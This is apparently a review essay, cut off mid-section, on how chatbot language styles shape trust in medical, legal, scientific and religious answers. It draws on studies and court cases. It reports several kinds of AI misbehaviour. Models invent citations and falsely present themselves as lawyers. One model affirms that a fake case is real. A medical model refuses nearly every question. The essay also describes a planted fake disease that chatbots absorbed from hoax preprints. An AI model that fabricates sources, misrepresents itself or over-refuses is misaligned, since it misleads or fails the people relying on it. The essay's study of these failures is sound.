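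A chatbot could give the wrong paracetamol dose in a chatty style, such as "Good question! For someone your size, two grams every six hours is absolutely fine," or in a formal one, such as "Adults: 2 g every 6 hours. Maximum 8 g in 24 hours." Readers might trust the chatty version because it sounds like someone who has thought about this particular patient, and the formal version because it sounds like an institution's rule for everybody. A chatbot can also combine the two styles, like a friendly doctor who uses technical terms.

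A developer therefore can't assume that a less chatty chatbot will make users more careful. Liao and Sundar measured belief in false answers, while the study of health workers compared responses to good and bad advice. A voice that increases trust overall can still be good if most of the added trust goes to correct answers.

### Separating the causes

*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that people trust chatbots because they write fluently, seem socially present, respond consistently and save users effort. The list is useful, but the paper doesn't test these possible causes against one another. The experiments above also fail to separate several possible causes.

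The evidence is clearest for length, which Steyvers and colleagues varied directly. Longer explanations made readers more confident without improving their judgment. Length could also help explain a result from the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. People accepted GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, but they also contained more mathematics. When arguing for a correct answer, GPT-5 made false statements in about 5% of conversations, compared with 35% for human advisers, so people may have accepted its answers more often because it explained them better.

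The evidence on whether reasons and explanations make people believe a chatbot is mixed. Telling GPT-4o to be accurate greatly reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories, which suggests that people respond to apparent evidence. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people in which adding an explanation to an AI system's advice made no difference to how confident they were in their decisions. They were more confident when the system's certainty was high, and this had a larger effect than whether the advice was correct. Both effects were less than half a point on a 7-point scale.

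Liao and Sundar provide direct experimental evidence for an effect of friendliness, but their "conversational" style may combine several features, such as warmth and tailoring. None of these experiments tests the effect of polish alone by comparing how people respond to the same wrong answer in smooth and clumsy prose.

There is also very little direct evidence on professional register. None of these experiments changes only everyday language into technical language while keeping the claim, its length, the reasons and the apparent source the same. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) comes closest, comparing eight chatbots whose wording differed in attitude, authority and style of reasoning. Ratings of the chatbots' competence differed, but differences in trust fell just short of statistical significance. However, the study varied the chatbots' personalities, and a chatbot can sound authoritative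 without sounding like a doctor or a lawyer.

Appealing to authority may even be a poor way to persuade. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues analysed, models that did so succeeded less often, though the link disappeared once the researchers controlled for other strategies. An explicit appeal to authority ("physicists agree that...") differs from a register, which can suggest expertise without mentioning it.

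### Who resists?

Some people distrust anything a machine writes. Jones and colleagues note that earlier research found people trusting computers too little in some situations and too much in others. In their experiment, 94% of the people who talked to GPT-5 correctly guessed that it was an AI, so most of those who followed its advice did not mistake it for a person.

Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI less were harder to persuade, and so were people who used it often. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who enjoy thinking hard were also more resistant. But being hard to persuade is not the same as being able to tell true claims from false ones, since people with little trust in AI were harder to talk out of a conspiracy theory as well as into one.

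## What happens when the language is a doctor's?

People who don't know who wrote a medical answer tend to trust a language model's answer at least as much as a doctor's, even if physicians have doubts about it. But in an experiment on medical decisions, people often failed to get good advice from a chatbot that was able to give it.

### Judging an answer without knowing its author

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues ran three online experiments, with 100 people in each, for *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), which *NEJM AI* published in 2025. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer questions from the public, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, answer them too. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the model's answers, and the researchers used those judgments to put 56% of the answers in a high-accuracy group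 and 44% in a low-accuracy group. The experiments used 30 answers from each group and 30 from doctors.

In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and felt about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

In the second, participants imagined they were the patient and rated the answers without knowing the source. All ratings except validity run from 1 to 5.

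| | Doctors | Model, high accuracy | Model, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who thought the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Easy to understand | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

The high-accuracy answers scored higher than the doctors' on validity, trust and completeness, and the low-accuracy ones scored about the same as the doctors'. Participants leaned towards following all three kinds of answer. The differences in the last two rows are small enough to be due to chance.

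Comparing the model's two groups of answers better shows how well readers notice errors, because the same program wrote both. Readers accepted 95% of the better answers and 87% of the worse ones, a difference of only 8 percentage points.

But some of the answers in the low-accuracy group may not have been bad. The physicians could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked if an answer was accurate, and one "yes" with three "maybes" was enough to put it in the lower group. They also knew that a machine had written the answers. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, later rated the model's answers about as highly as the doctors'. Three of the original four rated the model's answers lower for accuracy, strength and completeness. Knowing the source may have made them look harder for mistakes or judge unfairly. If they judged unfairly, readers were right to accept some of the answers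 in the lower group.

A more serious weakness of the comparison with doctors is that they tend to answer questions on such forums voluntarily, and probably aim to be useful rather than to write the best answer they can, as Hedrih (2025) points out in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*. One person asked HealthTap how to tape their fingers to prevent injuries in American football. The doctor's reply is hard to follow and full of typing errors ("circulaiton"), but it warns that a tight ring of tape can cut off the blood supply. GPT-3's reply is clear and grammatical, but it recommends taping the fingers together without mentioning the blood supply.

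So participants may have preferred tidy writing to hurried writing. Shekar and colleagues argue that the language can't explain their results, because the three kinds of answer didn't differ significantly in length, sentiment or readability. But their readability formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so it misses typing errors and muddled grammar. Participants also found the doctors' answers harder to understand. Having an editor tidy the doctors' answers before anyone rated them would have shown how much of the preference came from presentation.

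In the third experiment, Shekar and colleagues labelled answers as coming from a doctor, from AI or from a doctor with help from AI, whatever their real source. The labels made little difference to most ratings, but people trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them. The words were the same under every label, so the extra trust came from the supposed author's status as a doctor. Laws against implying a medical licence aim to protect this kind of trust.

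The "doctor" label did not noticeably raise trust in the low-accuracy answers. Readers may have sensed that something was wrong with those answers. But each combination of label and answer received only about 110 ratings, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Advice that gets lost in conversation

Shekar and colleagues asked people to judge a finished answer to someone else's question. Real patients have to describe the problem themselves and then decide what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,298 people in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in *Nature Medicine*.

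Doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home, with conditions ranging from hay fever to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions they had considered. Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

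Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and searched the conversations for any mention of a relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

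People who used these models did much worse than the models alone. In every chatbot group, they named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and picked the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group picked the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Much of the loss happened before the chatbot gave any advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The missing symptoms came up later in just seven of those. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

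Participants also missed correct conditions when choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Style could have contributed to this second loss. If a chatbot describes tension headache and brain haemorrhage in equally assured prose, the wording doesn't help a patient choose between them. Two participants also seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". But Bean and colleagues didn't vary the style, and participants often ignored correct suggestions, so fluent prose didn't make them believe everything.

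A doctor knows which symptoms matter and asks about them, because patients often don't know what to mention. A chatbot may not ask, however much it sounds like a doctor, and the patient may not realise that a doctor would have wanted to know how suddenly the headache began.

In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the study, says that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it. His explanation fits the results for identifying conditions better than the results for recommending actions. Even when given the full scenario, the models recommended the wrong action 44% of the time on average.

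Better models may not solve the communication problem. Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024 and expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but they don't know whether patients would benefit. The models sometimes scored above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20% in the study. Simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, were also a misleading substitute for the participants. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they had difficulty with different scenarios than people did.

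### What diabetes patients and their doctors notice

*Between Knowledge and Care* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) defines the "fluency illusion" as the tendency of well-structured, confident language to give an impression of epistemic authority that the content may not justify. On their account, a patient notices the quality of the language, infers that the source knows what it is talking about, and acts on the medical advice without questioning it.

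Chen and colleagues studied type 2 diabetes, which patients largely manage themselves through daily decisions about food, exercise and drugs. They collected 784 questions that 21 patients in northern China remembered asking chatbots. Seven physicians then graded four models' answers to 66 of these questions. Each answer could earn up to 120 points, with 30 each for accuracy and safety, and 20 each for clarity, completeness and practical advice.

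GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average score, 103, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 98, ERNIE Bot 4.5 with 88 and Kimi K2 with 86. The models did best on factual questions, such as what a blood test measures, with an average of 99. They did worst on questions about taking medication, with an average of 88. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy score fell from about 27 out of 30 on the factual questions to about 20 on the medication questions.

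ERNIE Bot got the highest marks for practical advice, even though its answers were often inaccurate where safety was at stake. The physicians attributed those marks to its direct, step-by-step instructions. This style could be dangerous because patients can follow a clear instruction even when it is wrong.

In interviews, the physicians talked mostly about what was missing from otherwise good answers. One recalled an answer about metformin, a common diabetes drug, that played down the need to stop taking it before certain scans. Another said that answers about ketogenic diets gave the pros and cons but didn't clearly warn people with kidney disease to avoid these diets. Answers with such omissions read just as smoothly, so a patient who doesn't already know about the risk sees no sign that anything is missing.

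The interviews make the fluency illusion plausible but don't show that it happened to anyone, because they record what physicians feared patients would do. The patients never rated the answers that the physicians graded, and Chen and colleagues did not compare polished answers with rough ones. The patients also limited how much authority they gave the chatbot. One said that if AI and their doctor disagreed, "I will always follow the doctor." This protects patients only when they have a doctor's opinion to compare, and many of them turn to a chatbot because they can't easily see a specialist.

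Chen and colleagues report that ChatGPT's measured tone, along with its accuracy and structure, gave physicians, too, more confidence in it. One physician praised it for reminding users to consult a doctor, but a model can add that reminder to any answer, including a wrong one.

### False advice in a hospital note

Clinical language may also affect how models judge a claim. The physician Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested this in a study for *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, which HealthManagement.org's *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes in some detail. They asked 20 models whether texts contained incorrect or fabricated medical information, using three kinds of text:

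- real discharge notes, which hospitals write when patients leave, with one false recommendation that physicians had added
- 140 examples of health misinformation from social media
- short clinical scenarios that physicians had made up, each containing a false claim.

They also varied the question. In some versions it said that an experienced clinician endorsed the claim, or that many people supported it, or that ignoring it could have serious consequences. Taken together, Science-Based Medicine, HealthManagement.org and Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, give these rates of acceptance:

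| Text | Question | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | Neutral | 32% |
| Discharge notes | Neutral | 46% |
| Social media posts | Neutral | 9% |
| All three kinds | A senior clinician endorses the claim | 35% |
| All three kinds | Ignoring the claim could be serious | 34% |
| All three kinds | Many people support the claim | about 12% |

In the Mount Sinai press release *Can Medical AI Lie?*, study co-leader Eyal Klang concludes that, for these models, how a claim is written matters more than whether it is correct. But the gap between 46% and 9% may not be due to style, because the notes and the posts contained different claims. One false note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, which sounds like ordinary advice. One of the posts recommended putting garlic in the rectum to support the immune system. A model could reject the garlic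 claim more often than the milk claim even if both were written in the same style, and its training data may have included web pages that debunk popular myths.

Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* reports that the models saw "the exact same claim" in both styles, and Science-Based Medicine describes the test similarly. HealthManagement.org's account of the three collections doesn't fit that description. Physicians wrote the made-up scenarios too, yet the models accepted few of their false claims, which also counts against a simple effect of clinical language. The discharge notes may have been harder for the models mainly because each one contained a single plausible error among genuine medical details.

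Comparing the versions of the question is a cleaner test because the claim stayed the same. A senior clinician's endorsement raised acceptance by only 3 percentage points overall. It had no real effect on the social media claims, but it raised acceptance of the false claims in the notes and the scenarios. The appeal to popularity lowered acceptance by much more. Perhaps the models had learned from online arguments that "everyone says so" often introduces a weak claim.

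The rates also don't measure how well the models distinguished true advice from false. According to Dennstädt, the medical model MediPhi had an acceptance rate of 0% only because it refused to answer almost every question.

Among the models that did answer, GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims and the small model Gemma-3-4B accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted over 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, a medium-sized model released more than a year after GPT-4o, was the least likely to accept a false claim in practice. Models with extra training on medical text often did worse than general ones.

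These results suggest that current models, which are much more capable, would accept fewer false claims, but the study didn't test them. Omar recommends using the same texts to measure whether the rate falls with each generation. Even a low rate could matter in hospitals that use models to summarise patients' records. If a model copies a false dose from a note into a summary for the patient, the patient will read it in a document that appears to come from the hospital, with no sign of a mistake.

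### When a medical answer deserves trust

Trust in a chatbot's medical answers is sometimes justified. In the study by Shekar and colleagues, the physicians who didn't know who had written the answers found GPT-3's about as accurate as the doctors', and GPT-3 is now very old. Physicians gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 111 points out of 120 for its answers to factual questions about diabetes. One of them found the safety warnings in AI answers "more thorough than some doctors". People will usually be right to trust a chatbot's explanation of insulin resistance.

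People can also trust a model too little. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with access to a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, while the model alone did better than both. In another, radiologists with AI help read chest X-rays no better than those without it, and the AI alone again did better. A doctor who overrules a model because it is a machine may be making the reverse of the patient's mistake, judging the source by its status instead of its record.

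Marvin Kopka, a researcher who was not involved in the studies by Omar or Bean, told Live Science that chatbots can give "some pretty good recommendations" but that people without expertise can't judge whether an answer is correct. For them, the kind of question is a better guide to whether to trust the answer than its tone. In the diabetes study, physicians were happy for a chatbot to explain how a drug works but objected when it advised on changing the dose.

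The patients in that study asked chatbots about their condition before an appointment, so that they knew the vocabulary and had their questions ready. This use depends less on being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. One patient said that it saved time with the doctor, who could also correct anything the chatbot had got wrong.

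## What happens when the language is a lawyer's or a scientist's?

A patient who doubts a chatbot's advice usually has to ask somebody else. Legal and scientific writing ought to be easier to check, because legal arguments cite statutes and earlier cases, scientific papers cite other papers, and a doubtful reader can look them up. Most readers don't, so an invented citation is as persuasive as a real one until somebody tries to find it.

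Suppose a model wrote that 8 grams of paracetamol a day is safe and cited "(Keller et al., 2021)". The citation suggests that there is a study anyone can read. But a model can easily make up a reference, because the form of a reference appears far more often in its training data than any particular paper does.

### Does a citation raise trust by itself?

For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions through a website and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The site added no citations for some people, and one or five for others. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when the reader hovered over it. Some people's citations pointed to pages that a search engine had found for that answer, while others' pointed to random pages from the searches for other people's questions.

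People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but still more than answers with none. Five citations did not increase trust more than one did. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%, even though they could see the address without clicking.

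Participants gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or the checking may have caused the doubts. Many of the answers were probably right, so we can't tell from the experiment whether citations make people worse at spotting false answers. But a link to a page about a different question is a poor reason to trust an answer.

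If a reader has a 10% chance of checking each citation, a single invented one will go unnoticed 90% of the time. Six invented ones will all go unnoticed 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time. But in a lawsuit, the other side has good reason to check all six.

### Would people act on a model's legal advice?

*Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a survey experiment with over 900 participants, found that 21% had used a chatbot for legal advice. The vast majority of those users had found the advice credible and acted on it. Showing participants a marketing claim about GPT-4's performance on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass, did not significantly change their trust.

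*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's legal advice with lawyers' advice in three experiments with 288 people. The researchers wrote 18 questions about UK traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real ones on Reddit. GPT-4o answered all of them, and three lawyers each answered the questions in their own field. In the first two experiments, participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

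| | GPT-4o | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, source hidden | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First experiment, source named | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Second experiment, source hidden | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People slightly preferred the model's advice to the lawyers' when they didn't know who had written it. They were fairly willing to act on everything they read. When they knew the source, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. Naming the source seems to have helped the lawyers more than the model, though the evidence is weak.

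In the third experiment, 110 people guessed whether a lawyer or a model had written each answer. They did only a little better than chance, with a discrimination score of 0.59 (chance is 0.5).

Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complex wording for good advice. They measured complexity with the Lix score:

Lix = average number of words per sentence + percentage of words with more than six letters.

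The lawyers' answers score 57 on average, the same as a text with 25-word sentences in which 32% of the words are long. The model's answers average 72, the same as a text with 30-word sentences and 42% long words.

The experiments can't test this explanation, because complexity and authorship went together almost perfectly. The model's answers scored between 60 and 79, and the lawyers' between 49 and 65. Anything else that set the model apart could have produced the same preference. Earlier evidence is mixed. Readers in Oppenheimer's research thought less of authors who used needlessly long words, and lawyers judged plain-English contracts to be just as enforceable as contracts in legalese. But lay readers may expect legal advice to be difficult.

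Length doesn't explain the preference, since the lawyers wrote more, averaging 170 words to the model's 124. The wording of the rating scale may have mattered, because it was about acting on the advice. When a tenant asked about a landlord who had gone back on a promise to allow a dog, the lawyer discussed two legal arguments and called one hard to make. The model suggested negotiating and then contacting a housing charity, which is easier to act on.

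Three of the model's 18 answers also began with words such as "As a lawyer" or "As your legal advisor". These openings went beyond a lawyer's style and falsely presented the model as a lawyer. Schneiders and colleagues removed them for the third experiment, where they would have interfered with the guessing, but participants in the first two saw them.

The model's answers weren't always better in substance. One person asked about a parent's ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". The model accepted the name and explained what the section supposedly prohibits. The lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and explained that law instead. Someone else asked about a council that had rejected their metal fence. The model cited two planning laws and advised them to do as the council said. The lawyer replied that a fence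 of permitted height needs no planning permission unless the property is listed or in a protected area. A reader who trusted the model could have given up a fence they were entitled to build.

### What law professors prefer

Lay readers can't easily tell a wrong statute from a right one, but law professors usually can. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders et al., 2026), sixteen contract law professors wrote questions like those first-year students ask after class. Each professor then answered ten questions written by colleagues. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. NotebookLM could consult the course textbook.

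The professors compared pairs of answers without knowing who had written them, and chose the one they would rather give a student. When one answer was a model's and the other a colleague's, they chose the model's 75% of the time. All sixteen preferred the models overall. They flagged 3.5% of the models' answers and 12.1% of the professors' answers as harmful to learning.

Salinas and colleagues checked whether style could explain this by trying to predict the professors' choices from features of the wording, such as length, structure and confident tone. The models won more often than these features predicted. Answers that were longer or harder to read tended to win. The professors therefore favoured difficult prose, as the lay readers may have done, but they were much better placed to judge the content. A precise legal answer may need long words and sentences full of conditions, so preferring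 the more complex answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

The professors aimed to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and weren't supposed to look anything up, so they might have beaten the models with an hour and a library. Only 16 of the 60 professors invited took part, and those 16 came disproportionately from top law schools. The questions were also about general principles, so answering them didn't depend on finding the right section of a planning order.

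Still, the models did about as well on questions with a false premise, the sort GPT-4o mishandled in the case of the traffic ticket. Given the study, good content quite likely explains part of people's preference for AI answers about law. But lay readers who prefer the better answer may do so for reasons that would also lead them to prefer a bad one.

### Invented cases in court

The first well-known case of a chatbot inventing legal citations was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and the airline's lawyers couldn't find them. One of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's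 Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has kept a public database of such cases since April 2025. By 23 November 2026 it contained 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. Many entries record a warning or a demand for an explanation rather than a punishment. A separate UK tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

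The number of cases per quarter seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by the time of Robert's article. Charlotin largely attributes the fall to better models and tools, but it may shrink as older decisions come to light. Subtracting the 2026 cases from the total leaves 944 from earlier years, yet the database contained only about 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin therefore seems to have added more than 200 of them later.

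Charlotin also told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. That seems fair, given how many people now use AI to write court filings. Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings, so the researchers calibrated their method on filings with known hallucinations. Nobody knows how many AI-written filings contain invented cases that no judge has noticed.

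Most of the people in the database were representing themselves. In the database file from 12 October 2026, Vaquill AI (2026) counted 885 such entries from the United States and 587 involving lawyers. The number involving lawyers has grown quickly, from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

A person without a lawyer is still responsible for a brief that a chatbot wrote, but may have no access to the paid databases where lawyers look up cases. Judges seem to take this into account. Among Charlotin's entries for late April 2026, people representing themselves usually got a warning, while lawyers often had to pay $1,000 or more. Even without a fine, someone who cites an invented case can lose the argument it was meant to support. An Iowa appeals court treated one person's points as waived because that person had given no valid authority for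 them.

Occasionally an invented case gets into an official decision. In April 2026, a court in Quebec annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist. In May, the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order in the aftermath of a murder case, and Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having relied on AI in that matter. Both decisions had institutional authority until a court overturned them.

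Software that looks up real documents before answering reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools of this kind hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, a range that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quotes. Those tools are now old, but some of Charlotin's recent entries involve products sold to lawyers.

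As invented cases become rarer, other errors will make up more of the problem. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had since set aside, or conceded points that their client didn't need to concede. A model can also cite a real case for something the case doesn't say. Looking up the citation only confirms that the case exists, so a reader has to read the case to find the mistake.

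### Scientific prose without the science

Scientists met the same problem shortly before lawyers did. In November 2022, Meta released a public demo of a model called Galactica and withdrew it after three days. Meta had trained it on 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific documents, marking the citations so that it would learn to supply them. Visitors found that it would write a fluent encyclopedia article about the history of bears in space. The computer scientist Michael Black tested it on subjects he knew and complained that its answers were "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative".

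Galactica is far behind current models, but newer ones can mislead readers even when they summarise a real paper. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared nearly 5,000 summaries by ten models with the original texts to see whether the summaries claimed more than the research did. For example, a paper might report that a drug reduced pain in the adults who took part in a trial, and the summary might say that the drug reduces pain. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 overstated findings in this way in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts.

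Asking the models to be accurate made them more likely to overgeneralise. Newer models also tended to do worse than older ones, although all of them are now from earlier generations. Some of the summaries' changes are slight, since scientists themselves often switch to the present tense when they discuss their findings. The study also didn't test what readers came to believe. But patients need the details that the summaries lost, such as who took part and how they responded, to judge whether a result applies to them.

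### An invented disease

A model can also treat a claim as credible because it is presented in the form of a paper. The medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström, of the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and linked it to computer screens. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the idea came out of lectures to students on where language models get their data.

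According to Smithsonian Magazine, the team published blog posts about bixonimania and two fake preprints, which are papers posted online before review. ChatGPT might then tell people who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids that they had the condition. Futurism reports that Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and the search engine Perplexity also treated it as real. In 2026, ChatGPT told the journal *Nature* that the condition was probably made up, but said a few days later that it was real.

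The papers were laid out like research but mentioned *Star Trek*, *The Simpsons* and *The Lord of the Rings*, so any attentive reader would see the joke. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India still cited them in a paper for the journal *Cureus*, which later retracted it. The article also quotes Omar, who ran the study of false advice in hospital notes, as saying that models hallucinate more when a text looks professional.

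The scientific format may not be the main reason the chatbots presented the disease as real. Since the disease was new, nearly everything online about it came from the hoax, and a chatbot that searched for the name would have found no doctor who disagreed. If the false claim had been about paracetamol, a search would also have found thousands of correct leaflets. To find out how much the format contributed, Osmanovic Thunström would have needed to invent a second disease and describe it only in casual forum posts.

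### How often do models invent references?

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked two OpenAI models for short literature reviews and found that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. The invented references usually combined a real journal with the title of an article it had never published. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) adds that 18% of the invented references came with a link, compared with 5% of the real ones. In that study, a reference with a link was therefore more likely to be invented than one without, even though a link appears to let the reader check the source.

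More recent rates vary widely between models. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields, without letting them search the web, and checked 69,557 of the references automatically. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini invented the smallest share, 11.4%, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 the largest, 56.8%. The Haiku model it replaced had invented 48.8%. Every model did worse when asked for recent work than for classics, probably because fewer documents in the training text mention a recent paper.

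Those rates are slightly too high, because a follow-up check found that 8 of 75 supposedly invented references were real. Naser also tested mostly small or cheap models. But *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models, including some of the strongest of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found rates from 14% to 95%.

Models invent much less when they are asked to fill in the details of a reference, such as the authors, journal and volume. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), GPT-5 made up 2.2% of these details, a higher rate than the other two models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models left details out much more often than they made them up, and only about half of the references were completely correct.

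Newer models don't necessarily invent fewer references when working from memory. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared older and newer versions of four open models on research-level mathematics, without internet access.

| | Invented share of references, older version | Invented share of references, newer version |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10.2% | 20.1% |
| Kimi | 5.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen, smaller model | 21.5% | 21.0% |
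| Qwen, larger model | 22.2% | 14.7% |

The newer versions also cited far more often, so readers would see more invented references per answer in all four cases, even the one where the share of invented references fell. The paper suggests that developers had trained the newer models to search the web, and that this taught them to include papers and links in any answer that should look authoritative. Without a search tool, they still included sources but invented them. If that is right, this training makes citations more reliable when the models can search but more misleading when they can't.

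None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. A chatbot that searches the web and opens each source before citing it should invent far fewer references. It is therefore more useful for a reader to know whether the chatbot looked anything up than how scholarly its answer seems.

### Who checks the citations?

Courts have the strongest checks. The opposing lawyers want to find mistakes, the judge may check too, and the lawyer who signed the brief has to answer for it. In Vaquill AI's count, the median payment among American entries in which lawyers had to pay was $3,000, and the largest, in an Oregon case, was over $110,000. Courts have also suspended lawyers, and have said they would have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted their mistakes sooner. According to UNC Law Library, one state has a new rule requiring people to verify that the authorities in their filings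 exist.

Scientific journals rely on reviewers, who are volunteers and gain little by looking up every reference. Naser cites audits of conference papers that found invented references several expert reviewers had missed. When a journal learns of an invented reference, it can correct or retract the paper, but it can't fine the authors, and other papers may already have repeated the reference. *Cureus* retracted the bixonimania paper after the hoax became known, but most invented references aren't part of a hoax that someone will eventually reveal.

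Someone at home who asks a chatbot about a lease or a diet has no opponent, judge or reviewer to check the answer, but they can at least check whether a source exists. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers a free website for looking up American court cases, and searching for a paper's title takes a few seconds. Asking other models helps more with checking references than with checking ordinary facts. When at least three of Naser's models gave the same reference, it was real 95.6% of the time. Models seldom invent the same paper independently, though they can all misstate what a real one found.

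People may need to come across a fabricated citation before they start checking AI answers. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 law students in India about how they verify AI answers. Those who had come across invented citations several times averaged 4.2 out of 5 for verification, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. But the causation may run the other way, since a student who never looks up a case won't find out that it was invented.

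## What happens when the language is scriptural?

A correct drug dose is correct whoever writes it down, and a real court case is still real when a chatbot cites it. In religion, however, the same words can have authority from one speaker and none from another. A model can therefore get both the style and the doctrine right and still lack the authority that leads believers to accept a priest's blessing or obey a verse.

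### Where religious authority comes from

In Islam, a hadith is a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said, did or tacitly approved. *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes its text, the matn, from the isnad, the chain of narrators who passed it on. Even if a saying is wise and consistent with the rest of Islam, scholars have little reason to attribute it to the Prophet without a sound chain.

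Anybody can memorise the words a Catholic priest uses to forgive sins in confession, but the Church teaches that they have no such effect when a layperson says them.

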